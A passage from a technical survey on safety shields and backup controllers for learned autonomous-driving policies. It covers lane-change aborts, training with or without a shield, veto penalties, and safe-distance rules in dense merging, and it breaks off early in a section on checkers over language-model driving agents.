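*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection* adds that replacing the policy's action with a very different one might prevent the car from completing its task. A backup controller can also be wrong for the conditions, such as an icy road. *SL1-Simplex* (2020), a design for controlling the speed of self-driving cars, updates the backup controller's model of the vehicle while the car drives in unforeseen environments.

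### Abort, complete or brake halfway through a lane change

A lane change puts the car in two lanes at once for part of the maneuver. Suppose the lanes are 3.5 m wide, the car is 1.8 m wide, and it moves steadily into the left lane over 4 seconds. It starts to cross the line after about 1 second and leaves the old lane after about 3 seconds. For the 2 seconds in between, vehicles in either lane can hit it.

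Each way out helps against a different danger.

| Way out | Danger it addresses | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Abort | A car closing from behind in the new lane | The old place behind the truck is still free |
| Complete | The truck braking in the old lane | The gaps in the new lane are long enough |
| Brake between the lanes | Vehicles braking ahead in either lane | Followers in both lanes can slow down in time |

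Aborting a lane change takes time because the car first has to reverse its sideways motion. At a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s², the reversal takes 1.75 seconds. From the halfway point, the car needs about 2.8 seconds to clear the new lane by aborting, but 1 second to clear the old lane by completing. After 1.1 seconds, right after the car crosses the line, completing becomes the quicker way to get fully into one lane. But completing does not help if the danger is a fast car in the new lane.

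The safety test must therefore establish before the maneuver begins that the car will always have at least one way out, whatever the other vehicles do within the range of behavior the test allows for. If the car cannot abort, as in the set-based highway study, the test must cover the complete maneuver. If the system plans to abort when necessary, the test must also cover the old lane, since the car behind may close the gap as soon as the ego vehicle starts to leave.

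In a Simplex system, the backup may have to take over at any point in this maneuver. A proof that assumes the cruise control starts inside a lane does not apply to a car between lanes, so the designer also has to verify the backup from there. Returning control to the main controller mid-maneuver is also risky, and Luo and colleagues block it during lane changes, at intersections and on roundabouts.

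### The 2023 proof for a car pulling over

Eberhart and colleagues proved the safety of a Simplex design that includes lane changes. The ego vehicle has to cross to the shoulder lane and stop at a given point, with three other vehicles nearby. The main planner has two backups. The first carries out a complete plan for pulling over, which is valid as long as the other vehicles keep their speeds. If one of them changes speed, the second backup takes over and only keeps the RSS distance, by braking.

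The proof uses statements of the form

$$A:[P]\;\alpha\;[Q]:G.$$

If the control program $\alpha$ starts in a state where $P$ is true, and the assumption $A$ holds, then $G$ is true throughout and $Q$ is true at the end. Eberhart and colleagues derived two such statements for the design. The car stays at a safe distance whether or not the other vehicles change speed, but it is guaranteed to stop at the goal only if they keep their speeds.

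The model treats a car between lanes 1 and 2 as being in lane 1.5, where the distance rule covers vehicles ahead in both lanes. The car must already satisfy the rule for lane 1.5 before it turns. The backup controller can therefore take over halfway through a lane change, and its proof still applies.

Protection against vehicles behind is weaker because, when other vehicles change speed, the proof assumes that those behind keep their distance. In the truck example, the ego vehicle would break this assumption by cutting in 60 m ahead of the closing car, so a separate test has to check that car before the lane change starts.

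The simulations used a research planner from Mazda that generates many short paths and picks the best one. No collisions occurred, and the ego vehicle reached its stopping point in every setting where the other vehicles did not brake. In one run, a vehicle ahead braked for half a second while the ego vehicle was accelerating to merge. The braking backup took over and returned control after the other vehicle stopped braking, and the ego vehicle completed the merge. In another run, the vehicle ahead braked for 2 seconds, and the ego vehicle merged behind a neighboring car instead of in front of it.

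Because the proof assumes very little about the main planner, it would also apply to a learned policy. The simulations did not include one, so they do not show how often a learned policy would trigger the backups.

### No direct comparison in traffic

Other studies have put a Simplex system around learned lane changing. In *Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2021) combined a learned policy with a backup that avoids velocities leading to a collision. They report that it always kept the car safe in simulated dense traffic without reducing performance. In *Runtime Assurance of Learning-Based Lane Changing Control for Autonomous Driving Vehicles*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2022) proved their decision module correct and tested it on simulated highways in SUMO. They found that the car stayed reasonably efficient at different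 traffic volumes.

No driving study appears to have compared switching with per-action vetoes using the same policy, safety test, backup and traffic. Related comparisons in other fields point in different directions:

- In simulated spacecraft docking, *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) compared switching to a backup with making the smallest possible correction. The best version of switching produced agents that performed consistently well and did not come to depend on the backup.
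- For traffic lights, *Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that masking learned faster than a separate safety layer and did at least as well on every measure of vehicle traffic.

Neither study tests how a driver behind reacts when the ego vehicle brakes. A useful experiment in traffic would therefore keep the policy, safety test and backup controller the same, vary only how long the backup drives after a veto, and measure the effect on both the ego vehicle and the cars behind it.

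## Training with the shield or adding it afterwards

A designer can run the shield from the first training step, or train the policy without it in a simulator and add the shield afterwards. The car ends up shielded either way, but the two approaches can produce very different policies. In the 2020 highway study by Krasowski and colleagues, policies that had trained with the shield caused collisions in about a quarter of scenarios when tested without it, compared with about 1 percent for policies that had trained without it.

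### What each choice offers

Shielding from the start prevents the crashes that exploration would otherwise cause. It can also speed up learning, because the policy spends no steps on maneuvers that end in a crash. In the toy driving example of Alshiekh and colleagues, the car moves 3 pixels and turns by at most 7.5 degrees per step. The shield's only input is which walls are less than 60 pixels away, but that gives it up to 20 steps of warning. The shielded car learned faster than the unshielded one. In another task, a controller had to keep a water tank from overflowing or running dry. Learners found the best policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one.

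Training without a shield can also leave a policy unsafe even when its reward looks acceptable. In a grid world with lava, Pranger and Könighofer found that an unshielded learner settled at a reasonable reward but kept violating the safety rule throughout training.

A policy that trains with the shield can learn to plan around its vetoes. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) cites earlier studies in which a policy that did not account for its safety filter could keep attempting unsafe actions. On a highway, such a policy might repeatedly propose a left lane change beside an occupied lane when slowing down early would have opened a gap.

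Adding the shield afterwards is simpler because it works on a finished policy, and the designer can replace the shield without retraining. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds shields at deployment because a policy that was safe in simulation may not be safe on a real machine. According to the paper, such a shield can force safe but suboptimal behavior in dangerous situations, since most designs intervene only when the policy is about to take an unsafe action. The late, hard braking in the hilltop test described earlier is an example.

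### The 2020 cross-tests

Krasowski and colleagues tested each of their four policies with and without the shield. The table gives at-fault collisions, followed by the goal-reaching rate.

| Policy network | Training | Tested without shield | Tested with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Free | 1.3% / 95% | 0% / 87% |
| LSTM | Shielded | 23% / about 70% | 0% / 87.5% |
| Feedforward | Free | 0.8% / 97% | 0% / 87% |
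| Feedforward | Shielded | 27% / about 36% | 0% / 75% |

Without the shield, the shield-trained policies caused a collision every 44 to 52 seconds, in scenarios that lasted about 12 seconds. The feedforward policy also neither crashed nor reached its goal in more than a third of scenarios. It had apparently come to rely on the shield to make progress as well as to avoid collisions.

The right-hand column shows how the shield's vetoes and training with the shield each affected the goal-reaching rate. Adding the shield to the freely trained feedforward policy lowered its rate by 10 percentage points, which is the effect of the vetoes alone. Training with the shield lowered the rate by another 12 points. For the LSTM policy, the vetoes lowered the rate by 8 points, and training with the shield did not lower it further. However, the study trained only one policy of each kind, so the 12-point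 difference may be due to an unlucky training run.

Krasowski and colleagues conclude that adding the shield only at deployment does not reduce safety or performance. They still see faster learning as a reason to train with the shield, because doing so took one million steps instead of three million. However, the safety check was so slow that training with the shield took longer overall. Early in training, the shielded policies changed lanes about once per scenario, compared with five times for the unshielded ones.

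### Why a policy comes to depend on its shield

According to Krasowski and colleagues, the shield-trained policies collided because they had never received the large penalties that follow dangerous choices, and so had not learned to avoid such choices.

The earlier deep Q-network example, in which "change left" kept its value of 8.2 although another car was alongside, shows how this happens. The masked learning target keeps this number from distorting the values of other states but does not correct it. Without the mask, the network picks "change left" and the ego vehicle hits the other car. PPO, which the highway study used, has the same gap because it adjusts its probabilities only from the results of actions the car has taken.

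The shield also keeps the car out of dangerous states, so the policy gets no practice at recovering from them. For the cross-tests, the researchers switched off the whole safety layer, including the adaptive cruise control that had braked for the policies in training.

A policy's dependence on its shield does harm only when the shield fails. Alshiekh and colleagues say that a policy never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions if the shield always replaces them. But suppose a sensor fault disables the shield in one scenario out of 1,000, regardless of the traffic. A policy that crashes in 25 percent of unshielded scenarios would then crash in one scenario out of 4,000, and a policy that crashes in 1 percent would crash in one out of 100,000.

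### Does a shield limit what the policy can learn?

In theory, a policy trained with a shield can still learn the best behavior that the shield allows. Alshiekh and colleagues treat the traffic and the shield together as one Markov decision process, so any algorithm guaranteed to converge for ordinary Markov decision processes also converges for this one. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* likewise claims to prove that training with a safety filter can still produce the best possible policy under the safety constraint.

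The proof by Alshiekh and colleagues has conditions that a driving system can easily break. The shield must replace unsafe actions in the same way throughout training, so the proof does not cover a shield that the designer retunes partway through. The policy must also observe any memory the shield uses. An RSS shield, for example, must store whether the longitudinal or the lateral distance became too short last, because the required response depends on it. If the policy receives only positions and speeds, the same input can lead to different vetoes, which the policy can't learn to predict.

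Neither proof establishes how well a neural network will perform after a million steps, so the feedforward policy's lower goal-reaching rate does not contradict them.

### Penalizing vetoed proposals

One remedy for dependence is to let the policy learn from its vetoed choices. The survey by Krasowski and colleagues describes four ways to record a step in which the shield replaced the policy's action. Suppose the policy proposes "change left", the shield executes "keep lane", the reward is 1, and the best allowed maneuver in the next state has a value of 6.1. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a penalty of 2 points for the veto, the network learns toward these targets:

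| What the system stores | Target for "change left" | Target for "keep lane" |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 6.80 | None |
| Proposed action with penalty | 4.80 | None |
| Executed action | None | 6.80 |
| Both, with penalty | 4.80 | 6.80 |

Storing only the proposed action without a penalty is risky if the shield is ever turned off. When the shield replaces "change left" with staying in the lane, "change left" is credited with the result of staying, so the network learns that the two are equally good. Storing only the executed action gives the network no data on the blocked "change left", so its value estimate for that action remains arbitrary.

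Whether to store the proposed or the executed action also depends on the algorithm. PPO learns from actions that its current policy selected, so the survey recommends storing the proposed action. A deep Q-network can learn from any action, so storing the executed one suits it better. For continuous commands, the penalty can grow with the size of the correction. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) reports that earlier work used both constant and proportional penalties.

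In the survey's benchmark, adding a penalty improved training on the pendulum and quadrotor tasks. Alshiekh and colleagues got less favorable results in one of their grid worlds, where a robot had to visit two regions while avoiding a moving opponent. The only learner that found the shortest path submitted a ranked list of three actions and received no penalty for vetoed ones. The learners with penalties settled on longer routes.

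A likely reason is that, while exploring, the learner receives more penalties where the shield blocks more actions, so it learns to avoid those places. If a cautious driving shield needlessly blocks many actions at an intersection, the penalties could teach the car to choose a different route or wait farther back. Even with penalties, Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield on after training, because the final policy may still contain unsafe actions.

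### Storing a crash that did not happen

A masked policy never proposes a blocked maneuver, so there is no proposal to penalize. The system can instead record what the policy would have chosen without the mask. Zoon (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Shielding for Autonomous Vehicles*, used a similar method in CARLA. His network ranks all the actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. If the shield rejects the top choice, the system stores the executed action as usual and adds an invented experience in which the rejected action ended the episode in a collision.

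Ending the episode discourages an action much more strongly than an ordinary penalty does. In the example above, the target for "change left" was still 4.80 after the penalty because it included the value of the next state. An invented crash has no next state, so if the collision penalty is 10 points, the target is −10.

Zoon tested the method on a single-lane road with other vehicles ahead. He trained five policies with each of two shields and five without one, then ran every policy for 100 episodes with no shield active.

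| Training | Collisions per km | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 0.2 | 5.5 m/s |
| Shield that predicts the next state | 0.0 | 6.0 m/s |
| Shield based on a safe car-following model | 0.0 | 6.0 m/s |

Five hundred episodes of at most 30 seconds at 6 m/s cover up to 90 km, and the unshielded car would have about 18 collisions over 90 km at its measured rate. The difference in collisions is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although the difference in speed may be. Zoon suggests that the shield-trained policies learned more about danger because the shield rejected actions more often than the unshielded car crashed. The shield also rejected some actions that would not have directly caused a collision, which may have taught the policies to keep a safety margin.

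These policies did not depend on the shield the way the highway policies did. However, their task was much easier, since the car only had to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead. The share of actions the shield rejected rose until about episode 400 of 1,000, as the policies learned to drive faster, and then fell without reaching zero.

An invented crash can also be a false alarm. If the shield rejects a harmless lane change, the network learns that it ends in a collision. Zoon's second method avoids this by leaving the rewards unchanged and adding a term to the network's training error:

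$$w\sum_i O_i\,\frac{e^{\beta Q_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta Q_j}}$$

Here $O_i$ is 1 if the shield would reject action $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $w$ and $\beta$ are settings. The term is large when a rejected action has a high value compared with the others. With values of 8.2, 6.1 and 4.0 and $\beta=1$, rejecting the first action adds $0.88w$ to the error. If that action's value falls to 4.0, it adds only $0.10w$. The network learns to rank the action lower without learning that it causes a crash. Zoon reports that both methods taught the policy to avoid proposing unsafe actions.

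### Ruling out actions that cannot be optimal

In *Safety Through Permissibility*, Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024) extend the shield to block actions that are safe but useless. They call an action non-permissible if it cannot lead to the best possible return. If every unsafe action ends the episode with the lowest reward, unsafe actions are also non-permissible, so one set of rules can exclude both kinds.

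The lane-keeping test used TORCS, a racing simulator. When the car was more than halfway from the center of the road to the edge, the shield rejected any steering toward that edge and applied the same amount in the opposite direction. With the shield, the policy learned the task in 40 episodes, while the same algorithm without it struggled to find a solution.

Politowicz and colleagues compared this with a shield computed in advance by the method of Alshiekh and colleagues, which required them to reduce the steering to five discrete actions. The resulting policy often let the car's momentum carry it close to the right edge. They believe the policy was using the shield as a "crutch" and had not learned the consequences of its actions.

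How the system stored each step may explain much of the difference. The comparison method assigned the reward to the action the policy had proposed, so the policy could be rewarded for steering toward the edge when the shield had corrected it. The new method assigned the reward to the action after it had passed through the shield. The original scheme of Alshiekh and colleagues also updates the value of the executed action, so the result is evidence against one way of assigning rewards, not against precomputed shields in general.

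The steering rule is also too simple for traffic. Reversing the steering is reasonable on an empty track, but on a highway it could send the car into the next lane. The method guarantees only that the car takes no action on the forbidden list, not that it stays out of dangerous states.

### In a simulator and on a real road

Crashes in a simulator do no harm, so when the safety test is slow, a sensible default is to train without the shield and add it afterwards. Shielded training in the highway study needed a third as many steps, so it would have saved computing time only if each step took less than three times as long as an unshielded one, or about 0.34 seconds. Each step actually took 5.46 seconds. The later urban shield needed only 0.17 seconds per step, though on different hardware. A simple distance rule would probably be faster still, leaving little reason to keep the shield out of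 training.

Newer work by Ascari and colleagues supports shielding during training. Their shielded policies still solved their tasks optimally in a simplified city. They suggest testing in CARLA next.

A designer can also combine the two approaches by training without the shield until the policy has learned what causes crashes, then training with it so that the policy learns to plan around vetoes. Krasowski and colleagues did not test this sequence on the highway.

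On a real road, the shield has to run from the first training step. The number of steps also matters more there, because a faster computer cannot shorten the driving time. The car also needs the fallback controller discussed earlier, in case every action fails the shield's test. Krasowski and colleagues count the study by Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura, which shields high-level actions, among the methods that lose their guarantee in that case. Starting with a policy trained in the simulator would reduce the number of vetoes. Recording the remaining vetoes as penalties or invented crashes would let the policy learn from dangers without the car experiencing them.

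## Safety margins and traffic flow in dense merging

If a shield allows only merges that are safe in the worst case, the car can get stuck on the ramp. Designers can loosen the safety test in several ways, but each adds an assumption about other drivers. Studies usually measure how long the ego vehicle takes to merge, but rarely how much the merge delays other traffic.

### A 50 m requirement in traffic with 20 m gaps

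Suppose every car drives at 10 m/s, including the ego vehicle on the ramp. With the cautious values used earlier (a response time of 1 s, acceleration of 2 m/s², gentle braking of 4 m/s² and hard braking of 8 m/s²), the RSS distance is

$$10+1+\frac{12^2}{8}-\frac{10^2}{16}=22.75\ \text{m}.$$

The ego vehicle needs this distance both ahead and behind. If it is 4.5 m long, it can only merge into a gap of at least 50 m.

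At a density of 40 vehicles per kilometre, there is one car per 25 m of lane, which leaves a mean gap of about 20 m. If the gaps are all similar, a shield that requires 50 m blocks every merge. If they follow an exponential distribution, about 9 percent are longer than 50 m. But a merging car that matches the speed of the traffic stays beside the same gap, and slowing to 8 m/s on a 200 m ramp would bring it alongside only two more gaps.

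The shorter formula, with a reaction time of 0.32 s and equal braking, requires only 3.2 m ahead of the ego vehicle and 3.2 m behind it. The vehicle then needs a gap of 11 m, and the average gap is long enough.

This rule relies heavily on the driver behind. Suppose the ego vehicle merges 3.2 m ahead of a driver who takes 1 s to react, and the ego vehicle then has to brake at 8 m/s². The car behind hits it after 0.9 s, before its driver brakes, with a speed difference of about 7 m/s (26 km/h). The gap ahead is also risky if the ego vehicle can't brake as hard as the car in front. If it manages only 4 m/s² on a wet road while the car in front manages 8 m/s², it hits that car with a speed difference of about 5 m/s.

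Both dangers shrink once the drivers restore their usual gaps. The shorter rule therefore allows a few seconds in which sudden braking could cause a crash, but it includes no estimate of how likely such braking is.

### Merging depends on drivers who yield

People regularly merge into gaps that a worst-case rule would forbid. *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (Shetty, Yu and colleagues, 2020) compared the gaps that drivers used on US Highway 101 during a morning rush hour with those an automated car would need. It considered a worst case, in which the car ahead brakes to a stop while the car behind accelerates, and a milder case in which only the car ahead brakes.

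| Time | Speed in the lane | Observed gap | Gap needed, worst case | Gap needed, milder case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7:50–8:05 | 13.3 m/s | 43 m | 94 m | 52 m |
| 8:05–8:20 | 11.4 m/s | 36 m | 84 m | 46 m |
| 8:20–8:35 | 9.7 m/s | 27 m | 76 m | 41 m |

Shetty and colleagues conclude that an automated car cannot merge here with guaranteed safety unless it can predict the other drivers accurately. The result for the milder case depends on their assumption that the driver behind takes 2.5 s to react, which only about one driver in twenty exceeds. With a reaction time of 1.5 s, the gap needed in the second period falls from 46 to about 35 m, just within the observed 36 m, but the worst case would still require about 54 m.

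Some human merges are much tighter. *A model of communication-enabled traffic interactions* (2023) cites measurements from three Dutch highway sites, where drivers merging at less than 60 km/h had mean headways of 12.6, 13.4 and 36.1 m. These figures include the length of the leading vehicle, so the typical gap at two of the sites was 8 or 9 m.

Dense merges work because drivers adjust to each other. A driver on the main road slows down, the merging car moves in, and the gaps grow again. Worst-case prediction excludes this cooperation, because a yielding driver could change their mind. As in the earlier intersection example, the shield may block the ego vehicle even when another driver has stopped to let it go.

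### The cost of a missed merge

A car that finds no gap has to stop at the end of the ramp, which makes the next attempt harder. Accelerating at 2 m/s², it needs 5 seconds to get back to 10 m/s, while the car behind gains 25 m on it. The required gap grows from 50 to about 54 m under the cautious RSS rule, and from 11 to about 34 m under the shorter rule, which assumes both cars brake at 8 m/s². The average 20 m gap, which was long enough under the shorter rule while the ego vehicle was moving, is now too short under either rule.

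If the ego vehicle pulls out into a small gap, the driver behind may have to brake hard. For example, the ego vehicle might start from rest directly behind one car and accelerate at 2 m/s², with the next car 16 m back and approaching at 10 m/s. If that car's driver takes 1 s to react, they must then brake at 2.6 m/s² to barely avoid contact, or at 4.4 m/s² to keep 2 m of space.

*A Risk and Comfort Optimizing Motion Planning Scheme for Merging Scenarios* (2019) tested a planner in simulation at several levels of caution, with the other cars following the same trajectories each time. The less cautious settings merged more often, but they gave a rougher ride and more often had to abandon a merge with a fail-safe maneuver. The planner used this maneuver in about 10 percent of cases, for example when the car behind accelerated and closed the gap. No run ended in a collision.

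### Learning how to wait for a gap

A learned policy can respond to yielding drivers even if the safety test ignores their intentions. Kamran, Ren and Lauer (2021), in *High-level Decisions from a Safe Maneuver Catalog with Reinforcement Learning*, put the safety checks in the trajectory planner and let a deep Q-network choose only how the car waits.

Every 0.1 seconds, the planner checks whether the car can merge safely in the worst case. It assumes that the nearest car before the merge point accelerates at 4 m/s² up to 15 m/s, and that the nearest car beyond it brakes at 4 m/s² to a stop. The ego vehicle must clear the merge point half a second before the first car could arrive, and must be able to stop half a metre behind the second. If it can, it always merges. Otherwise, the network picks one of three maneuvers, all of which allow the car to stop before the merge point:

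- "Progressive" keeps the speed up and brakes late, in case a gap opens.
- "Defensive" slows down early and smoothly.
- "Cooperative" holds the speed steady and postpones the decision.

The network makes this choice every 0.6 seconds, based on the positions and speeds of the surrounding cars over the last 2.4 seconds. It earns 1 point for reaching the goal and loses points for jerk above 5 m/s³. The history helps it recognize when a driver is slowing to yield. With only the current observation, the average crossing time was 15.9 seconds instead of 14.1, and discomfort was about seven times as high.

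The table compares the learned policy with fixed strategies that use the same planner. The "neutral" strategy penalizes all jerk equally. Each cell gives the average crossing time in seconds, followed by the discomfort score, which is based on jerk above 5 m/s³.

| Speed of other cars | Chance of yielding | Always progressive | Always defensive | Neutral | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s | 10% | 11.0 / 27.9 | 14.7 / 8.8 | 13.8 / 1.9 | 13.3 / 0.9 |
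| 8 m/s | 70% | 9.2 / 26.9 | 12.2 / 7.6 | 12.8 / 1.4 | 9.4 / 1.7 |
| 15 m/s | 30% | 11.4 / 31.7 | 14.4 / 7.4 | 14.1 / 1.4 | 13.2 / 0.9 |
| 15 m/s | 70% | 9.5 / 28.9 | 11.7 / 3.7 | 11.7 / 2.2 | 9.7 / 1.1 |

The learned policy saved the most time when many drivers yielded. Compared with the neutral strategy, it saved 2.0 to 3.4 seconds when drivers had a 70 percent chance of yielding, but less than a second when the chance was 10 or 30 percent. The progressive strategy was slightly faster than the learned policy but caused 16 to 35 times as much discomfort. Kamran and colleagues report no collisions for the learned policy. They ran 50 benchmark episodes for each policy at several traffic densities.

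Yielding was easy to recognize in the simulation because cooperative drivers set a target speed of zero when the ego vehicle came close, while the others ignored it. Real drivers often slow down just enough to leave a small gap, which this planner would reject.

The planner's worst case also didn't cover everything the simulator allowed. The simulated cars could brake at up to 10 m/s², and some had target speeds above 15 m/s. The lack of collisions therefore depended partly on how the other cars happened to drive.

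### Shielded merging in 2025 and 2026

*Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* presents a method that lets the user choose how much risk the car takes. The user's preference and the traffic density determine a limit, between 0 and 0.1, on the expected safety cost. For example, the limit is 0.0595 at a density of 0.57 on the study's scale and a risk preference of 45 percent. For a user with a neutral preference, the limit is high in light traffic and low in dense traffic, where gaps are shorter.

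The shield is much less strict than RSS. It simulates each maneuver and checks for collisions with the predicted paths of nearby cars. A separate penalty discourages the policy from merging when a car in the target lane is within 5 m and driving at nearly the same speed.

The paper claims that the method greatly reduces safety violations without sacrificing traffic efficiency. But the efficiency reward depends on whether the ego vehicle keeps pace with traffic, adding 0.1 points when it drives close to the average speed and subtracting 0.5 otherwise. If its merge slows everyone down, the average falls too, and the vehicle can still earn the full reward.

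In the 2026 platoon-joining study described earlier, the trade-off for a low collision rate was abandoned maneuvers. No shielded merging study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report both the collision rate and the delay to surrounding traffic.

### What each way of loosening a shield assumes

A designer can replace the worst-case parameter values in responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) with values from recorded driving. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* fits the parameters to recorded driving data without needing many recorded collisions. *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety* replaces the maximum acceleration in the RSS distance formula and tests the modified distance on highway recordings from Shanghai.

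The table shows what such changes could do in the 10 m/s example. Each row keeps the changes above it.

| Assumption | Distance ahead | Distance behind | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious RSS values | 22.75 m | 22.75 m | 50 m |
| Rear car does not accelerate while responding | 16.25 m | 16.25 m | 37 m |
| Both cars brake equally hard | 10 m | 10 m | 24.5 m |
| Ego vehicle responds in 0.32 s | 3.2 m | 10 m | 17.7 m |
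| Driver behind also responds in 0.32 s | 3.2 m | 3.2 m | 10.9 m |

The fourth row already fits the average gap and still gives a human driver a full second to respond. The last row adds an assumption few people could meet. Using any of the measured values also means assuming that drivers will behave as they did in the recordings. Ordinary recordings contain few emergencies, so they provide the weakest evidence about emergency behavior, which matters most for a safe distance.

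When the shield predicts what other cars will do, it can leave out behavior that the law forbids. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues apply this to junctions with a blocked view, where each car may assume that a hidden car approaches no faster than a limit that depends on who has priority. This lets a car join the main road much as a human driver would, but it also assumes that other drivers know the rule and obey it. Right-of-way rules help less on a highway ramp, because the merging car usually has to give way. They would help more where the law requires drivers to take turns at the end of a lane.

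A shield could accept a shorter gap when a model predicts that the driver behind will make room. This assumes that the prediction is correct and that the driver will keep yielding until the merge is complete. Kamran and colleagues avoid this assumption because their network's prediction affects only how the car waits. Shetty and colleagues instead recommend radio communication, so that the cars can coordinate which goes first. The shield then depends on the other car having a radio, sending correct information and following the agreed order. They also warn that attackers could exploit the connection.

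With a probabilistic shield, the designer can lower $\lambda$, the minimum probability of safety required for a merge, until the car merges often enough. Safety then depends on the accuracy of the traffic model's probabilities, and someone has to decide that the remaining risk is acceptable. A risk that looks small for one merge can be large for a fleet. At $\lambda=0.999$, 10,000 cars that each merge twice a day could have up to about 20 collisions a day.

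**Requirements for progress.** A specification can require the car to merge eventually as well as never to collide. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, use a form of temporal logic that separates assumptions about the environment from requirements on the system. For a merge, such a specification might be

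$$G\,\neg\text{collision}\;\wedge\;(GF\,\text{gap}\rightarrow GF\,\text{merged}),$$

where $G$ means "always" and $GF$ means "again and again". The car must never collide, and if usable gaps keep appearing, it must eventually merge.

The shield blocks any action that would leave the car unable to meet the progress requirement. A policy could still wait forever, as with the earlier probabilistic shield. No amount of waiting can disprove the new assumption that usable gaps will keep appearing, because one could still come later, so a practical version would need a deadline.

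The software of Georgescu and colleagues weakens an assumption when the environment observably breaks it, and also weakens the requirements if necessary. In one example, a mine pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane. The original specification assumes that the two never occur together, and if they do, one requirement has to be weakened. A driving version would have to protect the collision requirement from being weakened. Georgescu and colleagues tested the method on the mine pump and an Atari game, not in traffic.

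### Do safe distances reduce throughput?

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who developed RSS, argue in *Vision Zero* (2018) that safe distances need not slow traffic. They propose a driver-assistance system that brakes early and gently when the gap becomes too short. Unlike a lower speed limit, the system intervenes only when a driver is not being careful. They did not measure its effect on traffic flow.

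If every car is 4.5 m long and keeps exactly the minimum gap, the flow in one lane is the speed divided by the sum of the car's length and the gap. In the second row of the table, the rear car starts braking immediately and takes one second to reach a deceleration of 4 m/s², as in the *Vision Zero* formula.

| Distance rule | Gap at 10 m/s | Cars per hour | Gap at 30 m/s | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
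| Cautious RSS values | 22.75 m | 1,320 | 103 m | 1,010 |
| Gradual braking, no delay | 11 m | 2,310 | 71 m | 1,430 |
| Equal braking, 0.32 s reaction | 3.2 m | 4,680 | 9.6 m | 7,660 |

A busy highway lane carries roughly 2,000 cars an hour. With these braking values, the *Vision Zero* rule would allow that flow at 10 m/s but not at 30 m/s.

The main reason, as in the earlier 120 m example, is the assumed difference in braking. Shi and colleagues derive the gap that their shielded cars settle into behind a leader at constant speed $w$:

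$$g^*=wr+\frac{d_L-d_E}{2d_Ld_E}\,w^2+\epsilon .$$

Here $r$ is the reaction time, $d_L$ and $d_E$ are the maximum decelerations of the leader and the ego vehicle, and $\epsilon$ is the gap that should remain after both have stopped. At 25 m/s, with $r=0.1$ s and $\epsilon=2$ m, the required gap is 4.5 m if both vehicles can brake equally hard. It rises to about 44 m if the leader can brake at 8 m/s² and the ego vehicle at only 4 m/s².

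Shi and colleagues also tested their car in heavy traffic on a simulated loop road. It averaged 26.3 m/s without crashing, compared with 25.6 m/s for a standard rule-based driver. A learned driver without these hard constraints averaged 25.9 m/s and crashed in 7 percent of runs. Safe-distance rules therefore did not slow this car down. However, the test measured only the car's own speed, and the car relied on a reaction time of a tenth of a second.

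Evidence on how automated driving affects overall traffic flow is mixed. *Assessment of the RSS Model Suitability using Graph Neural Network* (Ahn and Kim, 2022) reports that most simulation studies found RSS safe but harmful to traffic flow because its distances were longer than necessary. *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies* (Kesting, Treiber and Helbing, 2009) found that, with a suitable driving strategy, each additional percentage point of cars with adaptive cruise control raised road capacity by about 0.3 percent. This gain depends on how the cars follow each other, so a shield with long RSS distances might not produce it.

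Merging speed also affects road capacity. *Ramp Metering to Maximize Freeway Throughput under Vehicle Safety Constraints* (2022) simulated a highway where signals control how many cars enter from the ramps. Capacity fell downstream of one ramp, mainly because cars kept safe following distances and merged at low speed. Under one control policy, the loss disappeared once the cars reached free-flowing speed. A shield that makes cars stop at the end of the ramp could therefore reduce the main road's capacity even if every merge is safe.

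Reducing the ego vehicle's delay can increase the delay to other traffic. Suppose the ego vehicle waits 30 seconds for a long gap and then merges without disturbing anyone. The total delay is 30 seconds. If it instead takes a short gap at once and 20 drivers behind it lose 2 seconds each, the total is 40 seconds, although the ego vehicle loses no time. But if five cars are waiting behind it on the ramp, waiting for the long gap can bring the total delay to as much as 180 seconds.

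A fair comparison of shields requires the total travel time of all vehicles, including those on the ramp. Log replay cannot provide this total because the recorded cars never slow down for the ego vehicle.

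## Rule-based checkers over language-model driving agents

Since 2023, researchers have also used large language models to choose a car's maneuvers. A shield can check these choices much as it checks those of a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and in simulation it has prevented many collisions. But a language model can take seconds to answer, and most of the simulations paused until it answered.

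### From a traffic scene to a maneuver

*DiLu* (Wen, Fu and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the first such systems. Once every simulated second, a program turns the positions, speeds and accelerations of the cars in the highway-env simulator into a few sentences. It adds instructions, a list of available maneuvers and up to five similar cases from a memory. GPT-3.5 writes its reasoning, then the number of one of five maneuvers: accelerate, keep going, slow down, change left or change right. A parser reads the number, and the simulator carries out the maneuver.

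DiLu has no checker that could stop an unsafe maneuver. After each drive, GPT-4 reviews the decisions, corrects those that led to a crash and stores them as new cases. Without stored cases, the median run ended within 5 of the planned 30 seconds, but with 40 cases it lasted at least 25 seconds. In a separate comparison on ten test scenarios, DiLu completed 70 percent without a collision, so it still needs a shield. A reinforcement-learned policy performed about as well after 600,000 training episodes.

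### One rejected lane change

Suppose the ego vehicle is again driving at 25 m/s behind a truck, with another car approaching in the left lane. With a checker, the loop runs as follows:

1. The prompt describes a truck 100 m ahead at 22 m/s, and a car 60 m behind in the left lane at 30 m/s.
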